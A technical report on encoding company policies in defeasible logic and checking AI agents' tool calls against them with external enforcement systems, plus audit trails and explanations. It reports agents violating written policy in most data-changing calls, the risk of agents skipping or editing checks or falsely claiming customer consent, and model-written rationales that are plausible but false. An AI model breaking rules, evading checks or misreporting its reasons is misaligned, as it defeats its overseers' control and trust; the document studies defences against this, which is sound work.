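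Oren and colleagues draw a graph with norms as points and conflicts as lines, then treat the graph as a Dung argumentation framework. If preferences between the norms' sources leave some conflicts unresolved, one of their heuristics keeps the largest conflict-free set of norms. This counts all norms equally, so two minor guidelines that require deletion would override one board policy against it. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025) presents a newer method that also uses argumentation and graphs.

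Every detection method in the survey compares norms two at a time, which is the most important gap for an encoder. Such methods would miss a case like the maintenance window that has time for only two of three required jobs. Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. Their survey compares published descriptions and does not run the methods on the same cases, and they could not confirm the reported computing requirements of several methods, including the unification method.

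### A calculus without edited norms

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus object to methods that rewrite norms, because long chains of edits are hard to maintain. Like SocialBot, their 2024 calculus keeps every statement and infers what the speaker now believes. It uses the closure principle from SDL, so duties extend to more general acts and bans to more specific ones, unless a later, contrary statement defeats the inference. For example, a ban on deleting a record implies a ban on overwriting it. As with SocialBot, the order of the statements determines whether a narrower instruction creates an exception to a ban or the ban cancels the instruction.

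Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about pairs of norms that concern the same act, a general and a specific act, or partly overlapping acts. They conclude that lex specialis does not settle real conflicts between norms, where the later norm wins. In the cases where the more specific norm wins regardless of which norm came first, such as the earlier cooking example, they find no conflict.

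The proofs show that the calculus gives the intended results for these pairs. The conclusion about lex specialis is less convincing for company rules, because it concerns how specific the acts are, while company exceptions often cover the same act under a narrower condition. For example, r1 and r4 both concern deletion, so the calculus treats them as a direct conflict. If we read r4 as making deletion optional, r4 wins because it is newer. But reissuing r1 unchanged would make r1 win and remove the exception for open complaints, even though most lawyers would probably still regard r4 as an exception. The calculus also has no ranks, and the paper leaves norms from different people and institutions to future work.

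### Evidence from language-model agents

There is little evidence on how well MOISE, OperA or electronic institutions work when language models fill the roles. Olson and colleagues built SocialBot to plan under changing norms, but it did not include roles.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about sanctions. The researchers placed a newcomer agent (Gemma-3 4B, a small model) in a group with two established agents (both GPT-5-nano) to debate difficult exam questions. The group followed one of 48 hidden, arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with an invented word. If the newcomer broke the norm, the others answered only "No response.", which excluded the newcomer from their reasoning.

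A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even with a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Adding a separate component to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's answers helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of norm and the model. The agents also copied irrelevant habits. In one test, the only real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component inferred that every answer also needed a second symbol and two particular words. Penalising unnecessary imitation did not stop this copying.

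The experiment is a good reason to give each agent the rules for its role explicitly, although stronger models may do better. Company policies are written down, so an agent should not have to guess them from other agents' reactions. An agent that learned its duties from other agents' logs might also pick up their habits, and it may learn nothing from a sanction that does not identify the violated rule.

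## Applying the encoded rules to an AI agent's actions

An agent may still break rules it has been given in writing. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a customer-service agent on simulated airline tasks with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the agent's calls that changed data, such as booking cancellations, 66.3% violated the clauses in the researchers' reference encoding. A company can reduce this risk by checking each action against its encoded rules before the agent takes it.

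### From a proposed action to a verdict

The check has four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as deleting a record, and software outside the agent intercepts it.
2. The software gives each relevant atom a truth value. For a deletion, these are closed24, register, release and complaint.
3. The engine applies the rules in force and returns a verdict.
4. The software lets the call proceed, blocks it or refers it to a person.

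The company has to decide in advance which verdict leads to which response. One reasonable assignment is:

| Result for the proposed call | Response |
|---|---|
| A duty or an explicit permission to make the call | Proceed |
| A duty not to make the call | Block |
| Opposing rules with no priority between them | Refer |
| A missing or unclear fact that could change the verdict | Refer |
| No applicable rule | The company's default, which can depend on whether the action is reversible |

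The software must run outside the agent, so that the agent cannot edit or skip the check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took this approach with a feature for its agent platform. *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (AWS, 2025) describes the feature as deterministic controls that operate outside the agent's code. As with electronic institutions, the check applies only to actions that pass through it, so the agent must not have direct access to the database.

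The facts should not come from the agent either. NOMOS, a system that turns written policies into such checks, takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter checker, written in the proof language Lean, that reads the live database before each decision. A customer's confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact action the customer saw. An agent therefore cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has already agreed.

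If the hold register is offline when the agent proposes to delete a record, a defeasible logic engine has no fact from which to derive "hold". It therefore discards r2, and r1 requires deletion even if the record is on hold. LeanGuard instead distinguishes a condition that is false from one it could not evaluate, and it denies the call if any relevant condition could not be evaluated. The company can get the same protection by adding an atom for "the register search succeeded" and blocking deletion unless that atom is proved.

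An agent can still complete a task after one of its calls is blocked. Sankar and colleagues tested five language models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Without a check, the models completed 72.7% of tasks. When LeanGuard returned only a notice that a call had been blocked, completion fell to 68.9%. When it also returned the violated rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, completion was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without a check.

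### Giving vague terms a truth value

A date calculation settles closed24, but someone or something has to judge whether a complaint is still open before the engine can apply r4.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides this work between language models and formal rules. Its system reviews confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating guidelines. A language model first turns each guideline into a logical formula and writes a true-or-false question for every atom in it. One guideline covers spoken information that counts as confidential only after written confirmation, and it allows at most ten days for that confirmation. One question is whether the contract covers spoken disclosures, and another is whether the deadline is ten days or less. If the contract allows 30 days, the answers make the formula true and the system reports a problem.

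During a review, a language model answers each question from the relevant clauses and cites supporting text, but it does not decide whether the contract complies. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the answers.

The researchers compared the results with 475 decisions that the company's lawyers had verified, covering 95 guidelines and five contracts. All methods in the main comparison used GPT-4.1.

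| Method | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 475 decisions | F1 for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "compliant" | 86.5% | 64 | – |
| Ask the model directly | 75.8% | 115 | 42.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 31 | 73.7% |

F1 combines precision, the share of reported problems that are real, with recall, the share of real problems that the system reports. If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). It is the more informative measure here because a reviewer who never finds a problem would still be right in 86.5% of cases. (The paper puts the compliant share at roughly 70%, which does not fit that figure.)

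PolicyGuard made about half as many errors as the useless reviewer and far fewer than the model alone. Lawyers would still have a good deal of work to do at its F1 score, which fell to 55.3% on a contract with only about five problems. The test for each guideline used a passage that should trigger the rule, so it could reveal missed problems but not false alarms.

Part of the improvement came from clearer rules rather than formal logic. In a separate comparison over ten runs, the model was 76.1% accurate when given the raw guideline. Adding a rewritten rule that stated the forbidden effect precisely raised accuracy to 84.4%, and the full system reached 93.4%. A company that lacks the resources to formalize its policies would probably still benefit from rewriting them more precisely.

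The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may need less help. PolicyGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did outperform an agent that used the newer Opus 4.6 and read the guidelines itself (F1 of 70.8% against 65.4%), but that test covered only 40 guidelines and four contracts.

Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, about 3% of PolicyGuard's decisions varied across ten runs. An auditor who asks the questions again may therefore get different answers, so the company should store each answer with the text that supported it.

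#### The open complaint

For r4, the company could replace the question "Is the complaint open?" with two smaller ones: whether the customer reported a problem, and whether the customer has been silent for 90 days. Two classification rules then combine the answers:

- reported ⇒ complaint
- reported, silent90 ⇒ not-complaint

If the second rule has priority, a complaint closes after three months of silence. The support team may disagree with that priority, but can now see and change it. If a model answered the original question instead, it might apply a different standard to each customer.

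Some answers will remain uncertain, so the company should let the model answer "unclear", an option that PolicyGuard's true-or-false questions do not offer. The software can then run the engine once with the atom true and once with it false. If the record is under hold and the company has entered r2 > r1, both runs require the agent to keep the record, and nobody has to interpret the complaint. If the record is not under hold, the two runs differ, and the software should refer the case to a person. The number of runs doubles with each additional unclear atom, but few actions are likely to depend on more than two or three.

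### Systems available in late 2026

Several systems now check agents' tool calls against written policies. They differ in how they obtain the rules and how much they verify beforehand.

#### FORGE

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which uses Datalog, a rule language from database research. In simplified form, r1 and r2 could become:

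```
Allow(a) :- DeleteCall(a, x), Closed24(x).
Deny(a)  :- DeleteCall(a, x), Hold(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", so the second line blocks action a if a is a call to delete record x and x is under hold. Datalog terminates with a single result on any finite set of facts, and it does so in polynomial time for a fixed set of rules.

FORGE also records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so rules can refer to an action's history. For example, the company could forbid the agent from emailing a customer any text that depends on a held record, even if the agent summarised the record several steps earlier. Defeasible logic could express this rule too, but the company would have to supply the history as facts.

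Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the share of successful trials on six selected τ²-bench tasks from 58% to 98%. Because the tasks were few and selected, this is weak evidence about other policies. The guarantee also assumes that the policy matches what its writers intended and that the facts are accurate.

#### NOMOS

NOMOS uses a language model to extract candidate rules from a policy, then tests them with ordinary code before using them. Yu and colleagues found that many candidates named real tools but could not work. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

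| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | 79 | 53 |
| Candidates with structural defects | 36.7% | 13.2% |
| Rules that survived | 10 | 5 |
| Violations without the check | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) |
| Violations with the check | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The company could easily introduce the first defect by encoding "search the hold register before using any tool on a record", since the search itself is a tool call about the record. Structural tests would find this loop, but they would not notice that a rule misstates its clause. (How often translations go wrong is a separate question.)

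NOMOS therefore has a second test, which replays the rules over recordings of an agent that ran without checks. On a development task, this test found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the affected calls in successful runs. A rule that blocks so much successful work is probably wrong. The company could run the same kind of test with little effort by replaying r2 over last year's deletions.

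The fall in violations is large, but the airline figure depends on how one reads the policy. Under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation, the unchecked agent's violation rate was 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The rates count only actions that broke a rule, so an agent that neglected every duty to act would have a violation rate of zero. Task success therefore has to be measured as well. In the airline tests, some measures of repeated success improved.

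Once NOMOS has built its rules, it decides in microseconds without calling a language model. Yu and colleagues compared it with their own version of PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model checks every call that changes data. This PolicyGuard is unrelated to the contract reviewer of the same name. Their version increased average simulation time by 74%.

#### AWS Greenlight

Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists AWS Greenlight, a service available in preview, among the main announcements of its December conference. According to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts policies from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning, meaning logical proof by computer, then flags conflicting rules. Before accepting a change,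 the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight also searches for gaps in the rules and for sets of access rights that together allow an unintended action. One early user, the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Policies from so many independent sources almost certainly conflict, and finding those conflicts before deployment would be valuable.

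It is too optimistic to rely on AWS's claim, reported in Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026), that customers need to test each rule only once because a proof covers every situation. A proof can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right, as the analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). The proof also depends on tools accurately reporting what they did, so it does not cover the mistake if an identity check wrongly returns "verified".

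### What happens when the rules disagree

FORGE settles conflicts with a fixed policy, deny-overrides, under which any applicable prohibition beats every permission. It blocks an action if the rules derive Deny and lets it proceed if they derive only Allow. If they derive neither, the company's chosen default applies.

LeanGuard uses a stricter version of the same idea, with three kinds of rule. It allows an action only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies and no evaluation has failed. A permit can never override a prohibition or an unmet requirement.

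Amazon has long used deny-overrides for ordinary access rights. In AWS's *Evaluation logic*, which documents access to a messaging service, an explicit denial overrides any permission, regardless of policy order. Greenlight flags conflicts for people to resolve in advance and denies access to tools by default. A prospective customer should still ask Amazon which rule prevails if an AI agent encounters an unresolved conflict while running.

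| System | If rules disagree | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Prohibition prevails | Company's default |
| LeanGuard | Prohibition or unmet requirement prevails | Deny |
| AWS access policies | Explicit denial prevails | Deny |
| AWS Greenlight | Flags the conflict before deployment | Deny access to tools |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Higher-priority rule prevails; without a priority, neither duty follows | No duty follows |

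NOMOS also returns only "allow" or "block". The contract-reviewing PolicyGuard judges documents instead of actions, and its formulas can include exceptions as further atoms.

### The company's rules under both schemes

To run r1, r2 and r4 through deny-overrides, the encoder has to translate them into permissions and prohibitions for tool calls. r2 becomes a prohibition on deleting held records. r1 can become only a permission to delete, because the scheme cannot express a duty to act. r4 has no translation, because it permits the agent to keep a record, which involves no tool call.

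For the other scheme, suppose the company has entered r2 > r1 and r4 > r1. All the records below belong to accounts that closed at least 24 months ago.

| Record | Deny-overrides | Rule priorities |
|---|---|---|
| No hold, no complaint | Deletion allowed | Duty to delete |
| Open complaint | Deletion allowed | No duty to delete; permission to keep |
| Hold | Deletion blocked | Duty to keep |
| Hold and open complaint | Deletion blocked | Duty to keep |

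The two schemes agree on held records, and deny-overrides reaches the right answer there without anyone entering a priority.

They differ in the first row because an agent that never deletes anything passes every deny-overrides check while violating r1. In the second row, an agent that deletes whatever the check allows would remove records that the support team wanted to keep. An agent using priorities could keep these records by deleting only when it has a duty to. The encoder could get the same result under deny-overrides by turning r4 into a prohibition on deletion, but staff would then lose the choice that "may keep" gives them.

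#### When refusing to act is also a breach

Deny-overrides gives the right answer for r1 and r2 only because the prohibition happens to be the more important rule. Suppose a board policy requires the agent to delete a record within a month of a customer's erasure request, while a team guideline forbids deleting records with unpaid invoices. If a customer with an unpaid invoice asks for erasure, deny-overrides blocks the deletion. After a month the company has broken the board's policy, although the log shows a successful block.

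Reversing the scheme so that permissions always beat prohibitions does not help. The agent could then erase this customer's record, but it could also delete records under hold. Both cases give the scheme the same input, one applicable permission and one applicable prohibition, so any fixed policy must treat them alike, even though the correct answers are opposite. Rule-level priorities can distinguish the cases because the company can enter r2 > r1 and also rank the erasure rule above the invoice rule.

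An encoder can repair the Datalog version by adding "and the customer has not asked for erasure" to the invoice rule. This may be the simplest solution for a handful of exceptions, but it puts the board's content into the team's rule and creates the same maintenance problems as writing the hold exception into r1.

Two duties to act can also conflict without any prohibition. If one policy requires the agent to move a customer's file to Dublin and another requires it to move the file to Austin, a deny-overrides check allows both calls, and the file ends up wherever the agent sends it last.

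Priorities can resolve a conflict only if the company has entered them. Otherwise, the agent needs to ask a person to decide. Waiting may breach one of the duties, so when the agent asks, it should state the earliest deadline and which action the company can still undo. The agent could leave the file where it is until someone answers.

A more basic limitation is that a check that starts from a proposed action cannot detect a missed duty. If the agent forgets to send the report that r3 requires, it proposes no action for the software to check. The company should therefore also run the engine on a schedule, list the duties in force and compare them with the log of completed actions. To produce that list directly, the engine needs rules whose conclusions include duties, not just permissions and prohibitions.

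### What the simpler schemes do better

Deny-overrides needs no superiority relation, so nobody can leave out an entry or create a cycle. In defeasible logic, leaving out r2 > r1 could allow a held record to be deleted, whereas deny-overrides still blocks the deletion.

New rules are easier to review when they can only prohibit actions, because adding one cannot unblock anything. The legal department can then check its own ban without studying everyone else's rules. In defeasible logic, however, a new rule can defeat an old ban and allow an action that the engine previously blocked.

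A simple decision procedure is also easier to verify. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's program admits a call only if the formal policy allows it. Agents on τ²-bench executed at least 33 calls that this policy forbids without the check, and none with it. But the proof covers only the encoded rules. When a language model judged the conversations against the full written policy, it flagged 9.7% of them without the check and 5.6% with the check and bare denials. That judge can make mistakes, but the remaining cases suggest that the unencoded parts of a policy matter at least as much as the choice of engine.

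Deny-overrides is probably enough for an agent that only needs to stay within limits, such as one that answers questions and issues small refunds. The records agent also has duties to act, so it needs an engine that can derive them. The company can still put r2 in a separate deny-overrides check that runs after the engine, so that a wrong priority cannot cause the agent to delete a held record. If a court orders the company to delete such a record, counsel would have to release the hold before the agent could comply.

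## Explaining a decision to an auditor

A company may have to justify one of its agent's decisions months later, to an auditor who has only the stored evidence. To rerun the decision, the auditor needs, besides the verdict, the facts and their sources, the rule versions in force, the priorities among rules, the engine's semantics and the derivation.

### The record needed to rerun a decision

Suppose that on 12 November 2025, the agent proposes to delete record 4471 and the software blocks the call. The stored record could look like this:

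| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete record 4471; proposed by the records agent at 09:14; blocked |
| closed24 | True; the account database gives 3 September 2023 as the closing date |
| register | True; counsel added the record to the hold register on 6 October 2025 |
| release, complaint | Nothing found; both searches succeeded |
| Rules | r1 to r6, each with its clause, version and dates in force |
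| Priority | r2 > r1, because the board outranks the department; approved by the head of compliance |
| Semantics | Defeasible deontic logic with ambiguity blocking; engine name and version |

The derivation completes the record:

1. +∂_C closed24 (fact)
2. +∂_C register (fact)
3. +∂_C hold (r5 applies by line 2, and the engine discards r6 because there is no release notice)
4. +∂_O not-delete (r2 applies by line 3; its only opponent is r1, and r2 > r1)
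5. −∂_O delete (r1 is the only rule for this duty, and it does not beat r2)

The auditor can load the facts, rules and priorities into the same engine, or preferably a second one, and compare the results. If a language model supplied any of the facts, the record should also include the model's stored answer and the supporting text.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps such logs for agents that run for weeks. It records every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation in a tree, so that someone can trace an action back to the request behind it. In normal operation, the software adds to these logs but never edits them. Brady ran one agent for one operator over 23 days, which shows that this kind of logging is feasible but doesn't show that an outside auditor could use the logs.

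Rerunning the logged decisions cannot reveal a decision that was never logged, so the auditor should also compare the log with the database's own list of deletions, which the agent must not be able to edit.

### Three questions about record 4471

Software can fill in templates from the stored record to answer the questions an auditor is most likely to ask.

The record was kept because counsel entered it in the hold register on 6 October 2025, and Legal Hold Policy 2.3 forbids deleting held records.

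**Why was it not deleted?** Retention Standard 4.1 called for deletion because the account had been closed for more than 24 months. Legal Hold Policy 2.3 prevailed because the board issued it, and the board outranks the department that issued the standard.

**What change would reverse this?** To answer this, the software changes one item at a time and runs the engine again:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
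| No register entry | Duty to delete |
| Release notice added | Duty to delete |
| Account closed only 20 months ago | Duty to keep |
| Open complaint added | Duty to keep |
| r2 > r1 removed | Neither duty |
| r1 > r2 instead of r2 > r1 | Duty to delete |

The second row depends on the semantics, since an engine that propagates ambiguity would derive neither duty.

The table also helps find a minimal set of facts that accounts for the verdict. Here that set contains only the register entry, since the duty to keep the record does not depend on the closing date. But the software has to check that the other facts do not undo the result. Without r2 > r1, the register entry alone would still yield a duty to keep the record, but adding closed24 would remove that duty, so the explanation "because it is in the register" would be wrong.

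### Explanations built from arguments

Formal argumentation is useful here because it keeps the objections to a verdict as well as its grounds. Suppose counsel adds a release notice to record 4471, and the company enters r6 > r5. The argument for deletion now prevails. An argument tree puts it at the top, with every argument that defeats it underneath, and a reply under each of those:

- Delete the record, because the account closed over 24 months ago (r1).
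  - Keep it, because its register entry makes it held (r5, r2).
    - It is not held, because it has a release notice (r6, and r6 > r5).

Nothing defeats the last argument, so the first one stands.

An auditor can also read the tree as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent argues for deletion, the opponent answers with the register entry, and the proponent answers with the release notice. The opponent then has no move left and loses. In games for grounded semantics, the proponent must have an answer to every move the opponent could make, and may not repeat an argument in the same line of play.

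Without r6 > r5, the opponent can reply to the release notice by citing the register entry again. The proponent could then only repeat the release notice, which this game forbids, so the proponent loses. This matches the earlier result that grounded semantics reaches no verdict on such a record. The auditor can also see from the game that the reasoning stopped at the question of whether the register or the notice prevails. In games for preferred semantics, the proponent may repeat the release notice and wins, because deletion belongs to one of the two preferred extensions.

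A full tree often contains more than the auditor asked about. When people ask "why?", they usually mean "why this rather than that?". Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, answer such questions by comparing two sets of arguments. If E is the extension, X the accepted argument and Y the rejected alternative, the explanation is:

Defending(X, E) ∩ NoDefAgainst(Y, E)

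Defending(X, E) contains the arguments in E that defend X, directly or through other arguments. NoDefAgainst(Y, E) contains the attackers of Y that E does not defend against. The answer to "why delete rather than keep?" is the argument from the release notice, because each set contains only that argument.

Borg and Bex illustrate the method with a simplified version of a Dutch police system for identifying fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and a shop under investigation with a suspicious web address counts as fraudulent. Withdrawing the complaint blocks the investigation unless the police know the owner. Registration with the chamber of commerce blocks the finding of fraud unless the registration was recently withdrawn. If someone asks why a shop counts as fraudulent when the investigation could have been blocked, the answer is that the police know its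 owner. The explanation leaves out the registration because it has no bearing on that question. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the system can use the arguments that directly attack the conclusion in its place.

For the original record 4471, before the release notice, this method's explanation leaves out the priority that decided the case. Once the engine has applied r2 > r1, the argument for keeping the record has no successful attackers. Borg and Bex prove that the explanation for accepting an argument is empty exactly when the argument has no attackers. The software should therefore also list the attacks that priorities cancelled.

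Another approach is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for a program that schedules nurses under twenty policies, some of them defeasible. Each violation carries a penalty, such as five points plus the number of missing nurses for an understaffed shift. To explain a choice, the software looks for penalties that the opposite choice would have incurred. For record 4471, it could report that deletion would have violated Legal Hold Policy 2.3. This explanation is easy to understand, but it omits r1, so an auditor would still have to ask whether keeping the record also broke a rule.

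### Derivations and rationales written afterwards

When the software blocks a deletion because the engine proved O not-delete, the derivation is part of the cause of the decision. It explains why the software blocked the deletion, but not why the agent proposed it.

A rationale that a language model writes afterwards is not derived from the process that produced the outcome. Suppose an agent without a rule engine fails to delete a record because the database timed out. If an auditor later asks why, the model could cite the Legal Hold Policy. That answer would be false, though plausible and consistent with company policy.

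Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, provide indirect evidence about explaining decisions to an auditor. They asked language models to explain 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud, then to rewrite each policy from the explanation alone. The reasoning models' explanations of the original and rewritten policies had similarity scores of 90.7% to 96.0%. But when the models predicted whether a policy would allow each of 20 requests, they were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. Half the requests were allowed, so guessing would score about 50%.

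The models are no longer current, and the test measured how well they understood a policy, not whether they truthfully reported the causes of their own actions. The results still show that an explanation's fluency and consistency are weak evidence that it is correct.

One remedy is to check the written explanation against formal rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, where counties must send applicants a notice giving the legal basis for a decision. A language model translates the regulations and the notice into logical formulas, and a solver then tests whether the notice, the decision and the facts are consistent with the law. If they are not, the solver returns a small set of conflicting requirements, each linked to its clause.

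The researchers tested 50 cases from appeal hearings. They also made an inconsistent version of each by reversing the decision but keeping the explanation, so a notice might cite excessive income as a reason to approve benefits. The solver classified about 98% of cases correctly. It was less reliable at identifying the relevant clause, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

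These results probably overstate how well the framework would work in practice, because a reversed decision is an unusually obvious error. A real notice is more likely to cite the wrong exception or leave out a condition. The same language model also translated the law and the notices, so if it mistranslated both in the same way, the solver would find no conflict.

### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

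Vatsa and colleagues also built PolicySummarizer, which describes in a short pattern what an access policy allows. They tested it with 41 graduate students and software engineers. In one task, participants worked out what a policy allowed. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but had the same effect. Everyone did both tasks first with the raw policy files and then with PolicySummarizer.

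| Sub-task | Correct with raw files | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Give an example of unintended access | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Identify added access | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Identify removed access | 39.0% | 92.7% |

All the improvements except the one in the second row were statistically significant. Because the raw files always came first, some of the gain could be due to practice. The researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the number of correct answers in the last row from 16 to about 28.5, well below the 38 they observed. This is good evidence that people review policies better with an accurate summary of their effects. PolicySummarizer does not show derivations or argument trees, so the study did not test whether those help.

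In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation closer to a derivation. Their system lets readers point at a figure in a chatbot's answer and see, in plain words, the steps that produced it. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants saw these steps, program code or no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with the plain steps than with code or no explanation. When every claim was correct, they rated the claims as more accurate with the steps than with no explanation. These results are only ratings, but the steps moved them in the right direction in both cases.

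Other results are less encouraging. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), adding explanations to AI advice raised people's share of correct answers only from 68% to 74%. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes findings that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on AI predictions, even incorrect ones, without significantly improving their performance.

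Experts do not necessarily like the forms of explanation that theory recommends. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to rate explanations of ten diagnoses. The physicians preferred a simple list of supporting findings to explanations of what would change the diagnosis or why the alternatives were unlikely, although they often ruled out alternatives in their own explanations. In interviews, they objected that the system gave no information about its reliability and used the same templates for every case. The study was small and did not measure whether the explanations led to better diagnoses.

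A company can run a more relevant test itself by planting errors in a set of past decisions, giving some auditors the derivations and others only the verdicts, and comparing how many errors each group finds. The errors should include wrong facts and badly encoded rules, because an orderly derivation could make auditors less likely to question either.

### What a correct trace leaves unproved

Rerunning the derivation for record 4471 proves that the verdict follows from the encoded rules and stored facts, but not that r2 means the same as Legal Hold Policy 2.3 or that counsel meant to put this customer's record in the register.

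Explanations usually show how a conclusion follows from the facts, but do not explain the facts themselves. *FÆRDXEL* (2024) presents an expert system for Danish traffic law that lets users click through the reasons for each conclusion. The system gives no further explanation for facts that someone entered, such as that the defendant was driving a certain car.

In the CalFresh study's worked case, a man with a monthly income of $2,678.41 lost his benefits for exceeding the income limit. The researchers' encoding gives the limit as $2,082, but the county's determination lists $1,354. The regulations contain both figures, for different categories of household. The man's income exceeded both, so the solver's answer was the same either way. If his income had been $1,700, the result would have depended on which limit applied, and the solver could not have determined that.

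An auditor therefore needs two further checks. Someone who did not write the encoding should compare each rule with its clause. A second reader should also take a random sample of decisions and classify their facts again from the original documents, without seeing the stored values. If 3% of decisions rest on a wrong fact, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The second reader may still miss the error by making the same mistake as the first.

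### Long traces and readers who do not know logic

The derivation for record 4471 has five lines, but one for a large rulebook could have hundreds. Longer explanations are harder to use, though the effect of length on accuracy is less certain. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a study of 600 people, found that accuracy fell as explanations grew longer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports that people took more time over long explanations and found them harder, but that the effect on accuracy was not significant.

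Contrastive explanations are shorter because they leave out whatever does not distinguish the verdict from its alternative. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) instead explains a conclusion using arguments that are sufficient or necessary for it. An interface can also show only the last step and let the auditor open the earlier ones, as FÆRDXEL does.

The number of traces may be a bigger problem than their length, but many will be identical apart from the record number. Under the company's rules, whether the agent should delete a record depends on four yes-or-no facts: closed24, complaint, register and release. These have only 16 combinations, so a million decisions under one version of the rules produce at most 16 different derivations. The auditor can read one of each and spend the remaining time checking the facts.

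Auditors who cannot read the notation need a translation. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) recommends the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument as intuitive for lawyers and jurors. Its six parts fit record 4471 well:

| Part | Record 4471 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent must keep the record |
| Grounds | The record is in the hold register |
| Warrant | Nobody may delete held records |
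| Backing | Legal Hold Policy 2.3, which the board adopted in 2024 |
| Qualifier | Normally |
| Rebuttal | Unless counsel has released the hold |

Fixed templates are the safest way to produce such text, because each part comes directly from the stored record. If the company wants a language model to write more natural explanations, it can copy a safeguard from PolicySummarizer. That tool uses a language model to simplify an exact but unreadable pattern, which for one small policy was over 4,000 characters long. It then measures how far the two versions agree:

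J = |exact ∩ simplified| / |exact ∪ simplified|

The numerator counts the requests that both patterns cover, and the denominator counts those that at least one covers, up to a maximum length. If J is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-stakes reviews, so the two versions must agree completely.

The software could check the model's text about a derivation by extracting the facts, rules and priorities it mentions and comparing them with the stored ones. If the text cited a rule the engine never used, or left out the priority r2 > r1, the auditor would get the template version.

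## Measuring the cost and accuracy of encoding

An explanation can match its derivation exactly and still mislead an auditor if someone encoded the rule badly. Researchers have timed people as they encode legal texts, compared the results, and scored language models on the same task. The studies are small, and most use statutes or industry codes rather than company policies.

### How long encoding takes

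At the anecdotal rate of four to five pages a day, one experienced coder would need 80 to 100 working days to encode 400 pages of company policies, not counting review. Horner and colleagues mention burnout among coders, as does *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*.

Cristani and colleagues measured encoding speed directly. They gave 30 people, most of them jurists, a workshop on defeasible deontic logic and kept the 14 who could encode accurately. Each of the 14 encoded seven extracts from Italian criminal and private law, taking 3.99 seconds per character on average. At that rate, a page of 1,800 characters takes about two hours, which agrees well with the anecdotal rate. The fastest rate was equivalent to 54 minutes a page and the slowest to nearly three hours. People who rated their legal expertise higher were only slightly faster.

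The longest extract had 2,344 characters, well under two pages, so the experiment could not measure how much time coders spend keeping terms consistent across a long rulebook. It also timed only people who had already shown they could do the encoding. If a company trained 30 of its own staff, half of them might be unable to do it.

Writing the rules may also be the smaller part of the work. Cristani and colleagues estimated the effort for the whole Italian Criminal Code, which has about 436,000 characters:

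| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Encode the law | 485 |
| Find test cases | 485 |
| Encode the test cases | 1,455 |
| Run the tests | 388 |
| Total | 2,813 |

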